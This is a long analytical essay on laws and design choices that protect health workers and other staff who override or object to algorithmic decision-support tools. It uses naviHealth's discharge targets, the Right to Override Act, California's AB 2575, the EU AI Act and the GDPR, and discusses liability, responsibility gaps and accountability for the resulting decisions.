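The best-known example of an employer reportedly holding staff to a prediction is NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group. NaviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Its nH Predict tool estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing details such as diagnosis, age and living situation with the records of about six million earlier patients. The patients in this case had Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the US public insurance for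 older people.

In November 2023 the journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT, a health news site, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length and later tightened the target to 1%. They drew on internal documents and former employees. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline or dismissal.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a care coordinator who approved even one extra day would have missed it. If it applied to the average across a caseload, a coordinator with 50 such patients would have had 10 extra days across all of them. One patient who stayed two weeks longer would have exceeded that allowance, and the coordinator would have had to shorten other patients' stays to meet the target.

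A target like this does not account for why a stay was longer. Suppose a man has finished his rehabilitation on day 20, as predicted, but his wife is dying in the same nursing home. A coordinator might accept that he no longer needs treatment and still think it wrong to separate them that week. Keeping him five more days would count as a 25% deviation, just as it would if the coordinator had forgotten to process his discharge.

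UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company describes it as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need. It says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that physicians make the decisions to refuse care. Even if all this is true, the targets could still matter, because a coordinator under pressure may influence which cases reach a physician and how they are presented.

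Patients and families sued in federal court in Minnesota the same month. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The families argue that their plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians and did not mention AI. The judge did not decide whether the tool had in practice replaced their judgement, and the parties then exchanged evidence. The surviving claims belong to the patients, so a victory would not compensate a coordinator who had lost a job for missing the target.

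### Nurses' accounts

Wells and Park (2026) describe the problem of finding someone who can override a system in the first place. *AI Comes for Nursing*, their report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, opens with a night shift worked by "Susan", a fictional nurse based on the combined experiences of real nurses. Susan had asked not to work that night, but all week she couldn't find anyone on the staff who could override the AI scheduling system.

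During the shift, a virtual nurse interrupts her while she is with one patient and sends her to another. She never learns the virtual nurse's name or location. Later, an older man throws a shoe at the screen of an AI nurse that is supposed to make discharge easier. The software can't recognize his accented speech, he doesn't understand how to follow up with his specialists, and he wants to talk to a human.

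Susan is a composite character whose experiences the researchers chose to illustrate their criticism, so her story can't show how common such nights are. Still, her problem with the schedule wouldn't appear in an override record, because nobody could override anything. A hospital could report that staff had never rejected a schedule and mistake this for satisfaction. Wells and Park also report that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. These nurses can't tell whether accepting or overriding a recommendation puts their jobs at greater risk.

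### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would give American health workers a right to override decision-support systems and some control over the resulting data. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Under the bill, any decision contrary to the software's output is an override. "Override data" means any data about following or departing from outputs, including audit logs. A list of nurses who always accept recommendations would therefore count too. The definition of a health care professional includes people who decide on coverage for health plans, so licensed nurses and therapists doing work like naviHealth's could qualify.

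Employers would have to let a professional override an output when the professional judges at the time that the override is "appropriate for the patient", or when the override is necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law.

The phrase "appropriate for the patient" leaves some room for moral reasons, because it is broader than "medically necessary". The nurse could say that a night on the ward is appropriate for a newly bereaved woman even though she is fit to leave. But the reason has to concern the patient. If the tool recommends another night for a man who is recovering well, the nurse may think this unfair to a sicker patient waiting on a trolley. Sending him home might be right, but the nurse would struggle to describe it as appropriate for *him*.

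The employer's policy would also have to ban the sharing of override data about a specific professional, or about a group small enough for others to work out who its members are. There are two exceptions:

- **Patients:** the employer may tell a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision made in the patient's care.
- **Legal action:** the ban does not apply in civil, criminal or administrative cases involving malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law.

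The bill doesn't define "sharing", which could be a serious gap. If the term means only disclosure outside the hospital, a ward manager could still rank the nurses. If it includes passing data between colleagues, the ban might stop the senior nurse from learning whose objection needs a reply. The bill doesn't ban collecting the data, and it expressly allows employers to review how well the software performs.

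The exception for legal action also affects what a nurse would want to write. A note that the widow is "fit for discharge" but should stay could help a hospital defend itself, or become evidence against the nurse if the widow fell on the ward that night. A nurse who foresees this may leave out the moral reason and record only that the widow seemed unsteady.

Each employer would need a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members of any union that represents the staff. It would advise on the rules for using the software, meet at least every three months and report its findings, which the employer would have to review. The committee could hear objections of principle, but it could not suspend a tool, and a hospital that disagreed with its report could keep using the software.

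The bill bars employers from punishing a professional for a permitted override. Punishment includes dismissal, a heavier work schedule, a retaliatory investigation and a poor performance review, so the ban would cover most of the ways a manager might enforce a target like naviHealth's. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill adopts the rules of proof that protect airline whistleblowers. Employees must show that the override contributed to the punishment, and employers must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that they would have taken the same action without the override.

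A separate clause protects anyone who seeks help from the employer, a government body or a union with an "AI/CDSS-related concern" (CDSS means clinical decision support system). This clause doesn't require an override or a clinical reason. A nurse who sends the widow home as instructed but reports that the tool is cruel to bereaved people would seem to be protected. For retaliation under this clause, a court could award damages of $10,000 to $100,000 per violation, compared with $5,000 to $20,000 for punishing an override.

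### California's AB 2575

California came much closer to passing such a law. Liz Ortega, the state legislator who introduced AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly that health workers were in "a double bind" because they were blamed if they followed the software and it was wrong, and risked retaliation if they overrode it.

According to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*, the state Senate voted 18 to 10 for the bill on 28 August 2026, short of the 21 votes it needed, but agreed to reconsider and passed it three days later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026). He had also vetoed a bill on health workers' rights and information technology in September 2022, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022) shows.

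A committee analysis from the California Legislature describes an early draft that, like the federal bill, covered overrides appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The final text dropped this wording and instead declared that workers who provide direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement within their scope of practice (the tasks their licence allows).

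The bill would have stopped employers from retaliating against these workers "based solely on" an override. It would have given the same protection to workers who relied on the software, which would have addressed both halves of Ortega's double bind. But "solely" is a hard standard to meet. A hospital that punished a nurse for overrides could also cite two late arrivals, and the nurse would have to show that these were a pretext.

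Workers would also have kept their existing duties, such as meeting the standard of care and following the employer's written policies, except for any policy that required them to accept the software's output. This exception would have closed an obvious loophole, but a hospital could still have required all medically fit patients to leave by 8 p.m., without mentioning the software, and disciplined the nurse for keeping the widow past that time.

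**The "failure to override" defence.** Suppose the tool gives a patient a score of 78 because of a faulty reading, the nurse accepts the recommendation, and the patient collapses at home. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to catch the mistake was a "superseding cause", a later event that frees the developer from liability. The bill would have barred developers and hospitals from making this argument. They could still have asked a court to assign the nurse part of the blame, or shown that they had given clear warnings about the tool's limits. The bar would not have applied in malpractice suits against individual clinicians.

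This defence gives a nurse who complies under protest a reason to hesitate before recording the protest. A written record proves that the nurse raised a concern, but also that the nurse foresaw a problem and went ahead.

Hospitals and insurers opposed the bill. California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition that included physicians, warned that staff could override the software without supervision and that hospitals could face liability for correcting a clinician's mistake through discipline or peer review. This would be a good objection to a bill that protected every override, but the final text, amended three more times after the letter, let the authorities consider evidence that a hospital had acted because of poor care. California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* still describes the bill as barring action against the worker "even when a patient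 is harmed".

Newsom vetoed the bill on the narrower ground that the Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law, would have to decide questions about clinical standards (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). His veto message did not discuss the "failure to override" defence. The bill's final text said the commissioner did not have to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital claimed to have disciplined a nurse for dangerous care, the commissioner could hardly judge whether that was the real reason without forming some view of the care. Legislators could meet this objection by having the nursing board advise the commissioner.

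National Nurses United, whose Californian affiliate sponsored the bill, said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses". That overstates the veto's effect, since California already forbids health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality or safety of care, although this law protects complaints more clearly than overrides.

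Newsom did sign a related bill, AB 1979. From 1 January 2027, it requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers keep their independent professional judgement when software informs care, according to *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. Nonalgorithmic points out that the requirement leaves open what happens when a clinician uses that judgement to resist a system the hospital has bought and told everyone to use.

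Another new law bars employers in general from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). An employer therefore could not let software automatically dismiss a nurse for having too many overrides, but a manager could still read the software's ranking and dismiss the nurse.

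### The EU's AI Act and data protection law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. The overseer must be able to stop the system, and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The system should also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

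The power to override under Article 14 doesn't depend on the overseer's reason. A nurse can use it because she thinks the discharge is cruel or because she doubts a blood pressure reading, which makes Article 14 broader than either American bill. But the article covers what the system and its overseer must be able to do, and doesn't forbid a manager from giving the overseer a bad review after an override. The Act separately extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, but sending a widow home to an empty house is not in itself a breach.

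The better reading of Article 26 is that overseers lack the authority it requires if they expect to lose their jobs for using the override button, although an employer could argue that a working button is enough. If courts accept the better reading, a target like naviHealth's might violate the article, but regulators would be protecting objectors only indirectly.

These duties don't yet apply. The EU had planned to start most of them in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including triage of emergency patients, recruitment and decisions about public benefits. It is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices. The discharge tool could fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device. The Act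 doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it gives an analyst who reviews targets no power to override.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

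The right belongs to the widow, not the nurse. The nurse's involvement normally keeps the discharge outside Article 22, because a decision that a person makes isn't solely automated. European data protection authorities have said that this involvement must be meaningful, which requires the person to have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

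Override records could help the people a system affects. Suppose an agency's staff have accepted 9,990 of 10,000 recommendations to refuse a benefit, and a memo shows that managers questioned everyone who made the ten exceptions. The acceptance rate alone might only mean that the software is accurate, but together with the memo it would be good evidence that the human review was a formality. An employer that punishes overrides weakens its claim that a person is in charge, which gives its lawyers a reason to side with staff who object.

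### Keeping override records private

An override record contains personal data about both the nurse and the patient. Under the GDPR, the nurse can ask for a copy of their own data, and the hospital has to state why it collects the data. If it collected the nurse's reasons to care for patients, it can't freely reuse them to rank staff.

Some moral objections have stronger protection under the GDPR, because employers need a specific legal ground to process data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs. A nurse who writes "my faith forbids me to take part" clearly reveals such a belief. A note such as "I don't think we should send her back alone tonight" probably doesn't, although years of such notes might reveal a lot about the nurse's outlook.

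Removing names does not always hide who objected. Suppose six nurses on a ward override the tool 12 times in May. In June one of them is on leave, and the other five override it three times for a similar mix of patients. The manager can guess that the absent nurse made about nine of the May overrides. Reporting combined totals for several wards every three months would make this harder, but it would also take longer to discover a problem on one ward.

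A hospital also sometimes needs names. The senior nurse has to know whom to reply to, and an auditor who finds that staff rarely make exceptions for patients with poor English has to know whether the pattern comes from everyone or from one person. Complete anonymity would protect the nurse who keeps the widow, but it would also protect a nurse who keeps only the patients they like.

The hospital could store the information in two places. The patient's record would show the nurse's name and reason to the people caring for her that night. Managers would receive only totals, and the underlying data would have a code in place of each name. A body outside the nurses' line of management, such as a committee like the one in the federal bill, would hold the list that links codes to names. It would release a name only on evidence of harm or discrimination, and would tell the nurse when it did. Nurses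 should be able to waive this protection, because someone who wants to challenge the tool publicly may need to prove that they objected.

This arrangement still depends on managers not opening the patient record to look up who wrote each objection. The hospital could log each time someone opens an objection and let the nurse see the log. That wouldn't stop a determined manager, but it would give the nurse evidence if the manager retaliated.

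### Moral reasons outside professional judgement

The two American bills treat an override as an exercise of professional judgement, so whether they would protect a moral objection depends on how much moral judgement counts as professional judgement.

Moral judgement may be a large part of a nurse's professional judgement. Nurses' codes of ethics require compassion and respect for a patient's dignity, so a nurse can plausibly claim that refusing to leave a bereaved woman alone is a professional judgement. A hospital would reply that the nurse's expertise is in care, and that it takes no expertise to see that going home to an empty house is sad. The nurse has the better argument, since a licence to care for people presumably covers more than their physical health, but neither bill settles the question. The table shows how each bill would probably treat four reasons for an override.

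| What the nurse thinks or does | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the widow because sending her home would be cruel | Probably protected, as appropriate for the patient | Protected if compassion counts as professional judgement |
| Sends a recovering man home because a stranger needs the bed more | Probably not protected | Protected only if allocating beds is within the nurse's scope of practice |
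| Rejects every recommendation because no ward should use the tool | Overrides not protected, but raising the concern is | Probably not protected |
| Follows the recommendation but reports that it is wrong | Report protected | Report not protected |

Caseworkers and analysts have less to rely on. A caseworker who uses IPIC, the Home Office tool that prompts staff to explain why they reject its recommendations but not why they accept them, has no licence or clinical code to appeal to. If the caseworker thinks it is wrong to detain a man while his daughter is in intensive care, no rule about professional judgement distinguishes that view from a personal preference.

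Laws against discrimination protect some moral convictions directly, but they fit conscientious refusal better than a moral objection to a single case. US employers must make reasonable allowances for religious beliefs, and the federal agency that enforces this rule extends it to moral beliefs held with the strength of religious ones. In Britain, a tribunal ruled in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) that a protected philosophical belief must be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. A caseworker who opposes all immigration detention might meet that test, but one who normally accepts detention and thinks it wrong in a particular case almost certainly wouldn't.

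It would be hard to write a law that protected every override made for a moral reason. A hospital can't function if staff may block any discharge out of sincere conviction, and some sincere convictions are prejudiced. These worries apply much less to a person who only states an objection. A nurse who writes that a discharge is wrong and then carries it out does not keep a bed from another patient. A law could therefore forbid punishment for recording a moral objection in good faith, whatever its ground, and keep the narrower tests for protecting people who act on one. The federal bill's clause on raising concerns comes close to this for health workers, but it would need wording that makes clear a moral concern counts.

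## Responsibility and liability for the decision

A law that protects the nurse from retaliation does not determine who is responsible if a patient is harmed. People who ask who is responsible may mean three different things by "responsible," and the answer often depends on which they mean.

Responsibility for a decision can mean moral responsibility, which is about who deserves blame. This requires some control over what happened. According to Matthias (2004) in *The responsibility gap*, a person has enough control only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. Responsibility can also mean legal liability, which is about who must pay compensation or face punishment, or the duty to explain a decision to those entitled to ask, such as a patient or regulator. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) call this duty accountability in *Computer Says No*, and note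 that managers can delegate responsibility for a task but usually can't delegate accountability for it.

Suppose the widow goes home and cries until morning but suffers no injury. If the nurse was right, somebody wronged the widow. A court would almost certainly award her nothing, because negligence law doesn't compensate people for a night of distress, but the hospital may still owe her an explanation.

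### Four histories

Now suppose that she breaks her hip that night. The table gives four ways this could happen.

| What the nurse does | What follows | What the record can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the discharge is wrong but accepts it without comment | The widow falls at home and lies there until morning | The nurse accepted a recommendation based on a score of 78 |
| Records an objection, gets no reply and sends her home | The same | The nurse thought the discharge wrong and went ahead, and nobody answered |
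| Overrides the tool | The widow falls on the ward | The nurse departed from the recommendation, and why, if the nurse gave a reason |
| Records an objection, which the senior nurse overrules | The widow falls at home and lies there until morning | The senior nurse knew of the objection, and how they answered it |

The nurse is probably most to blame morally if they complied in silence despite having a working override button. Yet this may also be their safest course legally, because the widow was medically fit and they followed the usual procedure. Writing an objection before complying is better, but it only partly excuses the nurse if they could have kept her in. The nurse has a stronger excuse if the senior nurse overruled them, but not a complete one, because they could still have refused to take part. If the nurse overrode the system, they are responsible for the decision to keep the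 widow and for her care on the ward, though the fall doesn't show that keeping her was a mistake.

**The senior nurse** is responsible if the objection reached them and they overruled or ignored it. They can hardly be held responsible if nobody raised it, unless they had made it clear that objections were unwelcome.

The hospital is responsible in every case for choosing the tool, the threshold and the number of staff on duty, and for deciding what would happen when nobody replied. In common-law countries, employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the hospital would probably pay any compensation. The nurse could still face discipline or lose their licence.

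**The developer** has a good defence, because the score was accurate and the tool worked as described. That defence would fail if a software fault had inflated the score, or if the developer had told the hospital that the tool took account of patients' home lives. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, but the use of a product can be cruel to bereaved people without the product being defective.

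Lawyers on either side might also overstate what a written objection proves. The nurse objected to leaving the widow alone in her grief, so the objection doesn't show that the nurse foresaw a fall. It doesn't show that the discharge was proper either, because "fit for discharge" was only the nurse's medical view.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can justly be blamed for what the machine does. A programmer writes each instruction of an ordinary program and can find and correct each mistake, but trains a neural network on examples and can't read what it has learned. If the machine goes on learning while in use, its surroundings also shape its behaviour. In one of his examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have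 predicted this, and the building's owner didn't choose it. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust because neither had enough control.

A decision-support system seems to close the responsibility gap by putting a person between the machine and the outcome. In a footnote, Matthias rejects this solution for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because the program was meant for places with no expert to check it and would be unnecessary where an expert was available. But hospitals buy plenty of software to assist experts they already employ. His account of control supports another objection, that reviewers who can't tell whether the output is right don't gain control over a decision by adding their names to it. Arkin's prototype, which has operators type their names to accept responsibility for a mission, would face the same difficulty wherever operators couldn't judge what the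 robot might do.

The discharge tool doesn't obviously create a gap of this kind. The nurse understood the widow's situation and could have kept her in hospital. Managers picked the threshold of 70 and could have foreseen that some patients above it would be recently bereaved. A gap would be more plausible if the hospital had retrained the tool on staff decisions for years, until it recommended discharge for bereaved patients although nobody had decided that it should. Even then, the hospital would have chosen to keep using a tool whose behaviour it couldn't predict. Matthias accepts a similar point about firms that sell adaptive lifts without warning of the dangers, but replies that there may be no safe alternative. A hospital does have a safe alternative, because nurses and doctors discharged patients before it bought the tool.

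A more ordinary gap appears when people divide up the work. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) point out in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* that designers have to plan for general cases, while decision-makers know the exceptions from experience. Some problems aren't clearly either side's job, and each may assume the other is handling them. The developer may have expected nurses to look out for bereavement, while the nurses thought the tool covered it. Here everyone had some control and could have closed the gap by talking before the hospital switched the tool on.

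### The moral crumple zone

When there is a responsibility gap, people usually still hold someone responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

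One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators misread the signs and shut off pumps that would have helped. Managers had also let a recurring problem with clogged filters continue for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

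Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to regain control. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

She doesn't claim that operators are blameless, and her article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. But the law can produce a similar result. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking down before the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

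Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the software. The technicians' only sign that something was wrong was patients' complaints of pain. Investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew there was a problem but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

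Recording an objection may make a nurse easier to blame, which is a concern for anyone designing an objection form. A nurse who accepts a false score in good faith resembles the Therac-25 technicians. A nurse who writes that a discharge is wrong, gets no reply and goes ahead is closer to the operators at Three Mile Island, and has also left written evidence that they knew of the problem.

### Green's critique of human oversight

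Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools they might otherwise have rejected. An agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

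The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar justification in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because it expected judges to use their discretion and disregard scores that didn't fit the other evidence.

The discharge tool could benefit in the same way. If a patients' group complained that the tool ignored bereavement, the hospital could point to the override button. If nurses seldom used the button, the hospital could say that they seldom saw a problem. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human review works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

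Human review does work in some cases. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. That would be roughly 570 correct overrides out of 640. The model alone would have missed hundreds of confirmed blood clots. This is strong evidence against the claim that reviewers add nothing, and evidence from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County supports the same conclusion.

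But the figures cover only cases in which the radiologists disagreed with the tool, so they don't show how many of its mistakes the radiologists accepted. Radiologists are also experts with time to look at the image, while reviewers in public agencies often have "a tight schedule" and many cases, as Green says in Hindi (2025), in *Green*. No later test can confirm that sending the widow home was wrong, as one can confirm a blood clot, so a hospital could never calculate a success rate for moral overrides that everyone would accept.

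Another defence, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that someone affected by a decision may want an answer from a person who understood it and could have decided otherwise. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein (2026) distinguishes three common reasons for human oversight: better performance, the value of human agency, and being able to assign responsibility. He says all three benefits are hard to demonstrate. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly discusses whether a human's mere presence makes a decision accountable or is largely symbolic. The widow would get more from an interview with a nurse who had considered keeping her in and could explain why they hadn't than from one who could only say that the score was 78.

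Green's critique and these defences are compatible. The hospital could keep the nurse's review because the nurse sometimes catches a wrong that the tool can't represent, but it shouldn't cite that review as proof that the tool is acceptable.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects blame. More than 1,300 participants, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality, either a brain bleed or a cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality.

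In every version of the brain bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found it, compared with 56% when the radiologist had worked without AI and 50% when the AI had missed it too. The cancer case showed a similar pattern. Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned how often the AI made errors.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. This time 282 participants read the brain bleed case, and the AI always flagged the scan. Some read that the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, and others that the radiologist looked both before and after. Nearly 75% of the first group thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with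 53% of the second. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict the results of real trials, and that a second reading might not help when the AI misses the abnormality.

Experts seem to judge somewhat like lay jurors. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, collected in 2023 and 2024. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Each participant read about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor had been.

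When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the doctor higher for accepting it (5.45) than for rejecting it (4.74), as did German physicians (6.03 and 5.31). When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting about equally. The American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which gave the same scenario to 2,000 people.

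A doctor who rejects standard advice from an AI therefore looks less reasonable, but only by about 0.7 points, and both groups still rated that doctor above the midpoint of 4. A recommendation to discharge a medically fit patient is very standard advice, so a nurse who rejects it might be rated lower by a similar amount.

### How expected liability discourages objections

Grayson Baird, an associate professor of radiology at Brown University and one of Bernstein's co-authors, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 of the AI's warnings and is right 90 times. Those 90 patients avoid needless tests, but the radiologist gets no credit. Any of the other ten could sue and use the AI's warning as evidence. A radiologist who only wants to avoid lawsuits should order the extra tests for all 100.

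Many radiologists already worry about liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% thought radiologists and manufacturers should share it.

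Accepting the tool's recommendation without objecting may be the nurse's safest legal choice, even if it is the worst moral one. A nurse who overrides the tool may be asked why they thought they knew better, and a written objection could be used as evidence against them. If jurors hold overrides and objections against nurses, an objection field would discourage nurses from recording the objections it was meant to collect.

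They may not, however. The radiologists in these experiments ignored a warning, but a nurse who keeps the widow in hospital is more cautious than the tool, and jurors may forgive excessive caution. The experiments also tested clinical disagreements, not moral objections. Researchers could settle much of this by giving mock jurors the four histories and asking whom they blame.

One remedy, suggested by the follow-up experiment, is for the nurse to enter a judgement before seeing the score. This may reduce automation bias and also look better in court, because the record shows that the nurse assessed the patient independently. Another remedy is confidentiality. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally keeps certain safety reports out of lawsuits when hospitals send them to specialist organisations. Similar protection for moral objections would let nurses write more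 freely, but it could deprive the widow of the best evidence that somebody had warned the hospital. A narrower rule would let her use the objection against the hospital but not against the nurse who wrote it.

### The reasonable commander

The law of war judges commanders by a standard similar to the one for doctors. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains that lawyers ask what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions, acting in good faith on what was known at the time.

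A commander can misjudge a situation without breaking the law. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway during the German retreat. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, but the tribunal judged his decision by how the situation had appeared to him.

Decision-support systems change what commanders know and how they weigh it. Dorsey warns of anchoring, in which people keep their later judgements too close to an early number. If the software estimates four civilian deaths, a commander may settle on five after reading a report that should have led them to estimate fifteen. Some militaries set a cutoff for expected civilian deaths, below which a strike may not need higher-level approval. An objection to a strike below the cutoff might never reach the officer who set it.

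Whether a recorded objection changes what a commander should have known depends on what the analyst wrote. Three possible notes about the same strike illustrate this:

- **"The estimate leaves out a family sheltering in the basement."** This is new information. A commander who read it and attacked without checking would find it much harder to claim that the decision was reasonable.
- **"Ten civilians will die, and I think that is too many for one junior fighter."** The commander already knew about the ten civilians. The note shows that another trained person weighed the same facts differently, which is some evidence about what a reasonable commander would decide, but weak evidence, since reasonable people disagree about such cases.
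- **"The strike is lawful, but we shouldn't do it."** This adds nothing to the legal case. It may still increase the commander's moral responsibility, because the commander can't say that nobody raised the question.

The last note matters because debates about responsible military AI concentrate on legal compliance, and what is lawful isn't always ethical, as Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026).

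An unread objection is a harder case because the commander didn't know what it said. But the law also requires feasible precautions, including efforts to verify targets, so a commander who set up a system that hid analysts' warnings could hardly rely on ignorance of them. Under a separate rule on command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes by forces under their control if they should have known about the crimes and failed to act. Repeated warnings that a unit was attacking civilians could help prove that its commander should have known. Moral objections to lawful strikes would not make a commander liable under this rule, because the strikes would not be crimes.

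### Accountability or blame

An objection field might make a hospital more accountable, or it might only shift blame to the nurse who uses it. In the case where nobody replies, investigators would find an accepted recommendation and a score of 78 even without the field. The field would also show them that the nurse thought the discharge was wrong, which counts mainly against the nurse. If the system also logged that the senior nurse opened the objection at 18:40 and closed it without replying, the senior nurse would have to explain that too.

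Colleen Taylor's emails about Robodebt are evidence that a written objection can expose the people who received it to criticism. The royal commission used them to criticise the head of her department, not Taylor. But her emails named their recipients, and the commission had the power to obtain them. It also reported about seven years after her first warning, and few cases involving a patient with a broken hip are likely to lead to a similar inquiry.

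Adensamer and colleagues warn that staff are often held responsible for decisions made with tools they had no say in choosing. Their tool, Vera, helps organisations map who is responsible for what and find unassigned responsibilities. A hospital could make such a map before it introduces the discharge tool, naming the person who set the threshold, the person who must respond to objections on each shift, and the manager accountable for a missing reply. The objection record could then automatically include these names, the tool's version and its known error rate.

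With those additions, the field would probably increase accountability, but if it contained only a text box and the nurse's name, it would mostly collect evidence against nurses. To check, the hospital could compare investigations of similar incidents before and after it introduced the field, counting how many led to changes in the threshold, staffing or management and how many led only to discipline for the nurse. The comparison should include incidents in which nobody objected, because nurses who expect blame will stop writing objections.
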